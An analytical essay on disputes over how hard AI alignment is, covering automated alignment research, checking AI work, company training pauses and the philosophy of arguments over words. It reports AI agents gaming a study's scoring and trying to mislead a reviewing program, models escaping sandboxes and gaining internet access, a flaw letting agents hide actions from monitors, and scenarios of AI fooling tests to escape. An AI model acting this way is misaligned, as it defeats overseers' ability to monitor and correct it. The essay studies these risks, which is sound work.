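Defining "hard" or "alignment" would not settle this dispute, because the parties can state it without either word. They disagree about what a system trained by the best methods that worked on its predecessors would do if it could permanently disable people's control over it. Yudkowsky expects it to disable that control, and Christiano thinks it may well not. They could argue about which system should count as the first critical one, but agreeing on that would only settle when to check their predictions.

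Garriga-Alonso has named some of his cruxes. He would take it as bad news if the values of successive models drifted further and further apart, or if aligning each new model took more effort than the last, even where people could still check the results. Barak would worry if models schemed against the people or models monitoring them. For moderates in general, the most telling bad result would probably be a fault that developers thought they had removed but that returned, better hidden, in a stronger model.

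Pessimists should become less pessimistic if alignment methods succeed where their theory predicts failure. Researchers could deliberately build models with hidden bad aims, as Hubinger recommends, and test whether methods developed on weak models can find and remove such aims in much stronger models. Publishing their predictions first would help. Yudkowsky complains that nobody can reliably give a system particular aims or check that it has them, so repeated success would answer part of his case.

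Further study of the July incident could change minds on either side. METR wants independent researchers to find out what in the training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that they could remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Christiano's view would gain support if removing the causes also prevented the behaviour in the next few generations of models, while Yudkowsky's would gain support if the behaviour returned in a form that the same monitoring missed.

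On Tom's figures, the choice of test matters a lot. Each time a model passes the original test, his odds that the methods will carry over are multiplied by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, so he would need 48 independent passes to raise his probability from 10 percent to about 59 percent. With a tougher test that bad methods would pass only half the time, he would need four. But real tests aren't fully independent, because none of them gives a system a genuine chance to take control. If systems behave differently when they have that chance, all the tests could miss the same failure.

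## Whether the remaining work will be done in time

Suppose Priya and Tom came to agree that alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years of work. They could still disagree about whether it will succeed. Priya might expect researchers to finish all the work before the first critical try, while Tom expects them to finish only a tenth of it. Learning more about how hard the work is would not settle this disagreement.

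People disagree about whether the remaining work will be done in time, for two main reasons. Some expect that AI systems will do much of the research before they become dangerous and that people will be able to check it, while others don't. They also disagree about whether developers and governments will allow enough time. Someone can be hopeful about AI's help and gloomy about governments, as Christiano is.

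### What checking has to achieve

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects AI systems to help with alignment well before they could cause a catastrophe, at first in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't make the problem go away.

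Somebody would have to check what these systems produced. Christiano is optimistic about that too, because he finds that in virtually every field, checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it.

How much easier it is matters a great deal. Suppose people have 100 researcher-years left, AI can produce unlimited research, and people use only what they have checked. If checking a piece of research takes a fraction k of the time that a person would need to produce it, the amount they can use, in researcher-years, is:

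100 ÷ k

If checking research takes a tenth as long as producing it, people can use 1,000 researcher-years of it, which is all that alignment needs. If checking takes half as long, they can use only 200, and the chance of success is about 19 percent by the straight-line rule that Priya and Tom used earlier. If checking takes as long as producing, AI adds nothing. This assumes that the checkers never make a mistake.

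### Why Yudkowsky thinks people can't check

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the list of dangers that Christiano was answering, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check a powerful AI's work because it considers options they would never think of, and its plans take effect in a world they only partly understand. He compares this to showing a correct air conditioner design to someone in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't know the physics needed to see why the air comes out cold. He adds that the AI might choose its outputs to deceive people.

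Christiano takes this argument to cover AI contributions to alignment research, though Yudkowsky doesn't single them out. Yudkowsky does say the field couldn't recognise real progress if somebody made it, and another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. If he is right, people can't reliably check even human work on alignment.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Christiano says checking alignment research is easier than producing it, and Yudkowsky says people can't check it. Both could be right, since checking could be much easier than producing and still be too hard. Christiano is also talking about AI that isn't yet dangerous, while Yudkowsky is talking about AI that is smarter than the people checking it. They still disagree substantively about whether AI will do valuable alignment research while people can catch its mistakes.

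Critics of Christiano's view sometimes argue that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would convince an expert would also work, so a system that searches for convincing proposals will mostly find bad ones. The same is true of the proposals that people could write, but people sometimes write good ones because they are usually trying to be right as well as convincing. The argument is therefore strongest against a system that has learned only to convince.

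Someone can reject Christiano's claim and still think that AI might be able to do the research. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that he gives "approximately-zero probability" to the view that Christiano is basically right about checking. But he gives a significant probability to people successfully handing most alignment work to AI, though he wouldn't expect this to usually work.

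### Leike's plan

In 2023 Leike led a new team at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he explained the team's plan to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher. That system would then work out how to align superintelligence, starting with a better version of itself. Leike wanted the whole problem solved by mid-2027, and OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

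He hoped to automate 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. If people had to do only one task in a hundred, the same number of people could produce a hundred times as much. But that holds only if they also have time to check the other 99.

Like Christiano, Leike thinks alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, but he says evaluating it still isn't easy. He wants AI assistants to help. People are bad at finding bugs in code, for example, but can often confirm a bug once an assistant points it out. Researchers can measure how much this helps by planting subtle flaws in good work and counting how often people find them with and without an assistant. They can also train a copy of the assistant to tell flawed work from sound work. If the copy can spot flaws that the assistant doesn't mention when asked for criticism, people can't rely on the assistant to tell them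 what is wrong.

Filan worried that an assistant might learn to write criticisms that merely sound right, and that people would then use it to train the next assistant, which would be even better at sounding right. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed building a deliberately deceptive model to test whether the method catches it.

Filan also asked what would be left for the AI researcher to do. He suggested that it would need to be creative, able to plan and knowledgeable about misalignment, which might already make it dangerous, and that if people could align it, they might have solved most of the problem themselves. Leike replied that nobody knows which abilities will arrive first, but that researchers can measure whether a system is better at helping them than at lying or escaping. He also thought the system could do a lot of good through small tasks, such as reading a paper and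 suggesting the next experiment.

The same AI can speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Leike argued that alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people work on it. This is true if AI adds the same amount of labour to both fields. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable, adding the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to each field raises alignment from a tenth of the other field's size to more than half. But if AI makes everyone ten times as productive, alignment remains a tenth of the other field's size.

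By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic and could report some progress. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the company's AI was writing almost all the code for its alignment research. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. But people were still deciding which research was worth doing. Leike suggests that if AI can't learn to make such decisions, it could try a great many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

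### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested an approach much like this. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request when someone disguises it |
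| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that conflicts with what it knows |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
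| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, looked at the score and tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy a stronger model's answers. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

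For each failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not tried to optimise for. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

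The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't try an idea, see its score and improve it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The comparison mainly shows that a lot of cheap trial and error can beat one untested idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training, while each human researcher received $150.

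A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's plan of using one system to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit covering the ten failures. The released model, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. The result is encouraging for small steps between models, but in a long series, every step would need to work.

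An AI monitor, followed by a second AI review, found that the agents had also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a winning method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

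The study supports Leike's claim that AI can do alignment research when progress is measurable. It doesn't show how people could check work that they can't judge, because people had already decided what counted as success and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that could be tested this way, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. All of the study's results are consistent with Yudkowsky's argument.

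### Errors that nobody intends

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that an AI that does research could mislead people without trying to. The paper is concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a dangerous one.

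If developers train an AI researcher to win human approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that people miss. Suppose a tenth of its proposals are sound, and reviewers accept all of those and 5 percent of the unsound ones. About 69 percent of the accepted proposals are then sound:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If further training makes the unsound proposals more convincing, so that reviewers accept half of them, only 18 percent of the accepted proposals are sound:

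0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

A large amount of research might then be less reassuring than it looked. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI behaves, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be at least 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to have the same blind spots.

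Human science has the same weaknesses, but later work often corrects the resulting mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not have time for such a correction, because an overconfident judgement could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

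How serious this is depends on how much of the remaining work is of this kind. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual work, where people can often check an argument only by thinking about it. But he expects automated experiments to help automate the rest.

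Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help settle this. In one, an AI team would hide errors in a set of research papers, and people with AI assistants would try to find them. The results would support Christiano's view if the people checking kept finding nearly all the errors as the AI team became more capable, and if checking took much less time than redoing the research. They would support Yudkowsky's view if the people checking missed more and more errors despite better assistants, especially if they also became more confident that the papers were sound.

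### Could people fail at a steam engine?

Research that people can check is still useful only if developers wait for it. Hubinger and Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, disagree about whether developers would wait, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment is no harder than the steam engine level on Olah's scale, which he takes to mean that they only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. Dickens replied in January 2026 that developers can't manage even this unless companies and governments take the risk of extinction more seriously.

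Dickens asks readers to imagine building a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, knowing that they will die if they get it wrong. Inventors had been making steam pumps since 1698, but pumps don't need brakes. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes and reportedly crashed into a wall.

Dickens describes two ways people could fail at alignment even if it is easy. In the first, a company aligns a fairly powerful model and then builds a superintelligence, on which the same methods stop working. The company could fix the methods if it had time to experiment, but the superintelligence passes the company's tests and escapes. In the second, the company knows how to align the system but doesn't finish the work, because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power.

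Hubinger and Dickens are discussing the same point on the scale, since Dickens assumes for the sake of argument that alignment is easy, though neither thinks it probably is. They disagree about how companies and governments will behave, not about how much work alignment would take if it were as hard as building a steam engine. In both of Dickens's stories, a more cautious company could have avoided the disaster.

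The first story also changes Hubinger's assumption, because a system that can fool its tests has faults that are not easy to detect. Only the second story is purely about institutions. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10 percent if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. Hubinger could accept that figure and still expect developers to succeed. So they may disagree less about institutions than Dickens's reply suggests, unless Hubinger thinks the risk in that case is far below 10 percent.

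Some moderates share Dickens's low opinion of institutions. Christiano thought in 2019 that humanity had an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the COVID pandemic made him less hopeful. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", so his forecast depends heavily on politics. Russell doesn't expect companies to produce aligned AI without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

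### The record in 2026

AI companies have now shown that they will sometimes pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Anthropic also paused some of its training during the year.

OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

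These pauses are some evidence for Christiano's view, which was more hopeful than Alfour's, that companies would slow down after a frightening result. No law seems to have forced OpenAI to stop, and it presumably lost time to its competitors by stopping. But the September pause lasted a month at most and affected one company, while Christiano and Alfour both expected safety worries to delay AI development by at least three months if the risks looked significant.

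The pauses also followed failures. A pessimist would have been wrong to predict that no company would ever stop, but right so far to predict short pauses after alarming incidents, with each company deciding for itself when to resume.

Outside checks have been useful but incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks before the report.

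Promises are weaker evidence than pauses, because a company can change its promises when they become hard to keep. In 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, the rules it wrote for itself about developing more capable models. The accord AI companies signed at the White House is also voluntary. We can't learn much from either about what a company would do if keeping its word meant falling behind a competitor.

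The moderates' case would be stronger if a leading company paused because of a worrying test result, before anything had escaped, and waited for outsiders to confirm that it had fixed the problem while a competitor carried on. It would also be stronger if governments required such a wait and enforced it. The pessimists' case would be stronger if a company released a system while independent evaluators were still warning of a serious flaw, or ended a pause early because a competitor was catching up.

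## When the choice of word is worth arguing about

Priya and Tom could agree on how much work alignment needs, how much of it people will do and how likely it is to succeed, and still argue over whether to call it hard. If they only want to understand alignment, they have no reason to keep arguing. But if they are advising a government, they may have a good reason, because the word they choose could affect what the government does.

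### Chili, torture and promises

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call an argument over how to use a word a metalinguistic negotiation. Each side uses the word in its own way, and by doing so recommends that others use it that way too. In their example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Both taste it, and Oscar says it's spicy, while Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and nothing has settled how hot food must be to count as spicy. They care about the threshold because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, though this habit need not be part of what "spicy" means.

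Oscar and Callie can both be saying something true, since they have different thresholds in mind. They disagree about whether they should both use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili. They could argue about that explicitly, but people usually just use the word and expect others to follow.

Some arguments about words are only about how people already talk. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in a country, two locals might give different answers, and a survey could show which was right. But Oscar and Callie could know everything about how people use "spicy" and still disagree about how to use it in their kitchen.

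A merely verbal dispute ends when the parties notice that they mean different things, but a negotiation over how to use a word continues. *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Rudolph, 2023) gives the example of two people arguing over whether the city of Buffalo is in the American Midwest. One relies on the government's map, which puts New York State outside the region. The other knows about the map but thinks Buffalo's industrial history and dialect make it Midwestern. Neither has misunderstood the other. Someone from Buffalo might care a good deal about the answer, because Americans associate the Midwest with a simpler and more virtuous way of life.

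Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as more serious examples. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture" and show that two people agree about everything an interrogator did. But people may judge the act far more severely if their community counts it as torture, so what ought to count as torture is still a practical question.

He makes a similar point about contracts and promises. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is only getting contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what "argument" means. The same kind of question could arise about OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on aligning superintelligence. A company that counted all its work on making chatbots behave as "alignment" might claim to have kept such a promise without doing much about superintelligence. Researchers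 who dismiss some alignment work as relabelled product improvement therefore have a practical reason to argue about the word.

### What the label might do

Busy people often act on summaries, so calling alignment "hard" can affect what they do, even though no law depends on the word. A funder who hears that alignment is hard might give more money because there is more to do, or less because the money seems likely to be wasted. A regulator who hears that alignment is solvable might leave companies to work on it, or might forbid them to release a system until they have solved it. The word "hard" might attract students who look for hard problems and put off those who want to work on something they expect to finish.

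We can only guess at these effects, and they could go in either direction, so we can't assume that a pessimist should want everyone to say "hard" or that a moderate should want everyone to say "solvable". Two people who agree completely about alignment could choose different words because they expect different reactions.

### A title for a minister's report

Suppose a minister asks Priya and Tom to report on whether companies should have to delay building a powerful AI system. They agree on the figures from their first worked example: people will complete 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years that alignment needs, which gives a 10 percent chance of success, and completing all 1,000 would raise the chance to 90 percent. By the straight-line rule they used before, every extra 90 researcher-years adds 8 percentage points.

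Tom wants to call the report *Alignment Is Hard*, because success is unlikely under current plans. Priya wants to call it *Alignment Is Solvable*, because success is likely if people do all the work needed. Each accepts that the other's title is true in the sense the other means it.

Both expect Priya's title to attract enough new researchers to add 90 researcher-years, which would raise the chance of success to 18 percent. They expect Tom's title to attract nobody, but it might persuade the minister to require a delay, leaving time for another 450 researcher-years. That would raise the chance of success by 40 points. If p is the probability that Tom's title brings about the delay, the chance of success with his title, in percent, is:

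10 + 40p

Tom thinks p is 50 percent, so he expects a 30 percent chance of success with his title. Priya thinks p is 10 percent, so she expects only 14 percent with his and prefers her own. The two titles do equally well when p is 20 percent:

10 + 40 × 0.2 = 18

Their argument over a word therefore depends on whether the minister is more than 20 percent likely to respond to "hard" by requiring a delay. This is a substantive question about the minister, which someone who had worked in the minister's office might help to answer but experiments on AI systems wouldn't.

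Suppose Priya comes to agree that p is 50 percent. She might still object to Tom's title because she expects the minister to take "hard" to mean that nobody knows how to do the work, which neither she nor Tom believes. She may think advisers shouldn't get the right decision by causing a misunderstanding, while Tom may think the danger justifies it. They would then agree on every estimate but still have a moral disagreement about how to give advice.

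They could avoid most of this by stating the practical question openly. They could write that the chance of success is about 10 percent on present plans, and about 50 percent if a delay allows another 450 researcher-years of work, and then recommend a delay or argue against one. The minister would learn what both titles were meant to convey, and could weigh the delay against its drawbacks without guessing whether "hard" was an estimate or a plea.

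Sometimes people have to choose a label, for instance when they name a research fund, but they can at least postpone the choice. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023), two linguists can't agree on what to call their paper's main argument, so one proposes a temporary joke name.

When the choice can't wait, the parties can give their reasons. Rudolph describes four grounds for criticising someone's choice of meaning:

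- It departs from common usage without a good reason. Campaigners who wanted people to count forced sex within marriage as rape did depart from the usage and law of their time, but they had a good reason.
- It makes a moral harm easier to commit or harder to recognise, as the older definition of rape did.
- It ignores a division that matters to science. Astronomers had this kind of reason for redefining "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto.
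- The speaker adopts it in bad faith, and wouldn't accept the same choice in another setting.

The scientific ground might favour using "hard" for the point on Hubinger's scale where people can no longer reliably detect misbehaviour, because research beyond that point needs different methods. Common usage might favour reserving the word for tasks that take a lot of work. The fourth ground would count against a company that told investors alignment was solvable and then told regulators it was too hard for anyone to meet a strict safety standard.

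### Can such negotiations explain disputes about value?

Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, accepts that people negotiate over words in this way. She argues against Sundell's stronger proposal that such negotiations could entirely explain disputes about beauty and taste. In her view, a negotiation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a real dispute about value.

To show that a negotiation isn't sufficient, she imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise a brilliant painter. After the painter seduces him, he calls her work beautiful. His new use of "beautiful" serves the interests of the people involved, but his reason for it has nothing to do with the quality of the painting. People could therefore negotiate over how to use "beautiful" without disagreeing about beauty. To show that a negotiation isn't necessary, she imagines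 two people who agree about every formal feature of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They may never have spoken to each other, and may have no shared purpose and no views about how anyone should use the word.

Plunkett and Sundell had already made a more modest claim in 2013. They said only that it is often plausible to analyse evaluative language as negotiation, without claiming that any particular kind must be analysed that way. That is enough for their main purpose, which is to stop philosophers from inferring that two people mean the same thing by a word merely because they really disagree. In 2023, they also distinguished a speaker's motive for joining a dispute from the view the speaker puts forward. On this account, the critic recommends a use of "beautiful" for a bad reason. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer Marques's point that the critic's recommendation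 needn't have anything to do with art.

They partly answer her case of the two strangers. People in a negotiation don't need a common purpose or any hope of persuading each other. When two guests on a sports radio programme argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete, they may be talking mainly to the listeners. But this answer doesn't cover strangers who have no view about how to use the word.

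Marques is clearly right that a negotiation over the word isn't necessary, since Priya and Tom could disagree about whether the minister should require a delay without caring what anybody calls the problem. Her other argument shows that people can negotiate over a label without disagreeing about what ought to be done. If Tom wanted the word "hard" only because it would bring his institute more grants, he and Priya would still be negotiating over the word, but his reason would have no bearing on alignment or good policy.

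### Do people know that they are negotiating?

Oscar would probably say that he was talking about chili and not about the word "spicy". Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, argues that such negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell suppose. Their account implies that a great many competent speakers don't know what they are saying or communicating, which she considers unacceptable. In her view, people who seem to contradict each other can convey a message about how to use a word only if they know that they mean different things by it.

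In reply to this kind of worry, Plunkett and Sundell say that people are often wrong about their own mental states, so someone can take part in a negotiation without realising it and may vigorously reject the description. In their 2023 paper, they mention Odrowąż-Sypniewska's criticism but do not answer it.

Rudolph argues that people can make a more limited kind of error, and illustrates it with a public dispute about American history. In 2019 the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence from Britain. Five historians called this a factual error because many colonists opposed slavery. Her defenders replied that it was a matter of interpretation, because people can reasonably differ over how many colonists must have had a motive before it counts as a motive of "the colonists".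 The two sides contradicted each other about what kind of dispute they were having, so at least one of them was wrong about that.

Rudolph thinks the dispute was at least partly about interpretation, but this doesn't make every interpretation equally good. The historians could be wrong about the kind of dispute they were in and still have the better interpretation. She also suggests that people sometimes insist a question is factual because they think nobody should even consider the other side's use of the word. The same may be true of some people who say alignment is "simply" hard.

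Odrowąż-Sypniewska's objection affects how we read published work, though not the case of Priya and Tom, who know that they use their words differently and are openly arguing over a title. For example, we would be guessing if we said that Hubinger and Leike were negotiating over what to call the problem when they chose their titles. When a researcher says that alignment is hard, we should take this as a claim about alignment unless there is evidence of another purpose. Christiano distinguished two senses of "difficult" when he answered Yudkowsky in 2018, but he used the distinction to say what he believed about the research and didn't argue for using either sense.

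### When the parties lack a shared framework

Priya and Tom can explain their words to each other, but Cohnitz is interested in people who may be unable to. He calls a conceptual disagreement "shallow" if it would disappear once fully rational parties distinguished the different meanings of their words. A "deep" conceptual disagreement also arises only because the parties use some word differently, but distinguishing the meanings doesn't resolve it, because at least one side can't acquire the concept it would need.

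Cohnitz adapts an example from Chalmers's 2009 paper *Ontological anti-realism*, in which humans and Martians look at two apples on a bare table. The humans count two objects. The Martians count three, because they also count the pair of apples as an object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects" and stop arguing. But he thinks they might go on arguing about which objects really exist, if each side had its own basic concept of existence and couldn't explain it in other terms.

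Cohnitz thinks the humans and Martians would be talking past each other, even though the method of elimination would make their dispute look like a substantive one about a bedrock concept. He wouldn't call the dispute merely verbal, though, because he reserves that term for disputes that people can easily resolve by drawing distinctions. He concludes that we can't use the usual tests to determine whether a dispute that survives them is about the world or only about concepts, and that we need other evidence.

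Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, describes two camps in the field, which she calls "Prosers" and "Poets". The first name comes from "prosaic alignment", which means work on aligning AI much like today's. Prosers tend to be more optimistic. They expect gradual progress and want to reproduce problems in the laboratory and fix them by trial and error. Poets tend to be more pessimistic. They expect sudden leaps, trust theory more, and hope to solve problems before they appear in real systems. Kosoy counts Christiano as a Proser, Yudkowsky as something of a Poet, and herself as a Poet, though she says hardly anyone is a purist.

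Unlike Humans and Martians, who expect exactly the same things to happen to the apples, Prosers and Poets expect different things to happen with AI, so their disagreement is at least partly substantive. We have to examine its parts separately to see how much of it is.

#### Gradual and sudden progress

The dispute over the pace of progress is partly verbal. Kosoy models AI progress as two smooth curves, one for AI that speeds up research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, and takes whichever is higher at each moment. Suppose a system's ability rises by 1 point a month until the second curve overtakes the first, and then by 20 points a month. A Proser could call this gradual because ability never jumps, while a Poet could call it sudden because the pace becomes 20 times faster at once.

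They can ask, without using either word, how many months people will have for experiments on systems that closely resemble the first dangerous one. Kosoy thinks several of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky, including the one over how much people can learn from experiments, follow from their different expectations about the pace of progress.

#### Experiments, theory and ignorance

Other parts of the disagreement concern standards of evidence. Kosoy values experiments, but thinks people lack the sound theory they need to interpret the results and apply them to new systems. Christiano also thinks people mostly don't yet know how much of what a system learns in training will carry over to new situations, though he thinks they can learn a lot about this in advance. They agree about what is known now, but disagree about whether that knowledge will improve quickly enough.

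Kosoy and Christiano also draw different lessons from how little people understand about AI. Kosoy repeats an argument, which she attributes to Yudkowsky, that if engineers overlook something important in a rocket's design, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than planned. On this view, the less people understand about AI, the more they should worry. Christiano treats the same ignorance as a reason not to be confident that alignment will fail. These claims are compatible, because ignorance could make failure more likely without making it nearly certain. The two sides still have to decide how much more likely. They could look at how often first attempts at other technologies failed, but they might disagree about which technologies are similar enough to AI.

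Past predictions could show which side reasons better, but only if there are enough of them on relevant subjects. Christiano points out that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, which they discovered in 2012. Kosoy agrees that the prediction was badly biased, but she thinks Prosers are often overconfident too, usually in the opposite direction. One mistake about physics is also weak evidence about someone's judgement of AI.

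#### An objection to the name

Yudkowsky objected to being called a Poet. He doesn't think people can solve alignment on paper or by experimenting on weak systems, and he wants humanity to stop building more powerful AI until it has increased human intelligence. The label matters for the same reason as Priya and Tom's title. A funder who took him for a typical Poet might wrongly conclude that he wanted more money for theory.

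His objection also shows that the views grouped together in each camp don't always go together, since he is a pessimist who doesn't put his hopes in theory. Kosoy, who does, is more optimistic than he is, partly because she expects powerful AI to take longer to arrive. It is therefore better to ask people what they expect than to infer it from their camp.

#### What the tests can do

The method of elimination helps separate these questions, but neither it nor double crux can settle which standard of evidence is right. If people with different standards would accept the same forecasting record as a test of those standards, they can make progress, though it may be slow.

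The tests also can't rule out a remaining deep conceptual disagreement. It may most likely concern Yudkowsky's idea of a powerful planner, which Ngo asked him to define precisely enough to produce predictions. Defining the idea might not be enough. Kosoy observes that people can check a formal proof line by line, but may have to learn a new way of describing a subject before they can judge a complicated informal argument about it. She is criticising plans to check an AI system's work in small pieces, but her point could also apply to researchers who know a rival's view only from short exchanges.

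One way to check whether someone has acquired a rival's concept is to ask them to predict how the rival would apply it. Cases are a better guide to meaning than definitions, as in Cohnitz's "bachelor" example. For example, a Proser could read descriptions of several imaginary AI systems and predict which ones a Poet would call powerful planners. If the Proser usually guessed wrong, the two might be talking past each other. If the Proser usually guessed right, but the two still disagreed about how the same system would behave, a missing concept would probably not explain their disagreement.
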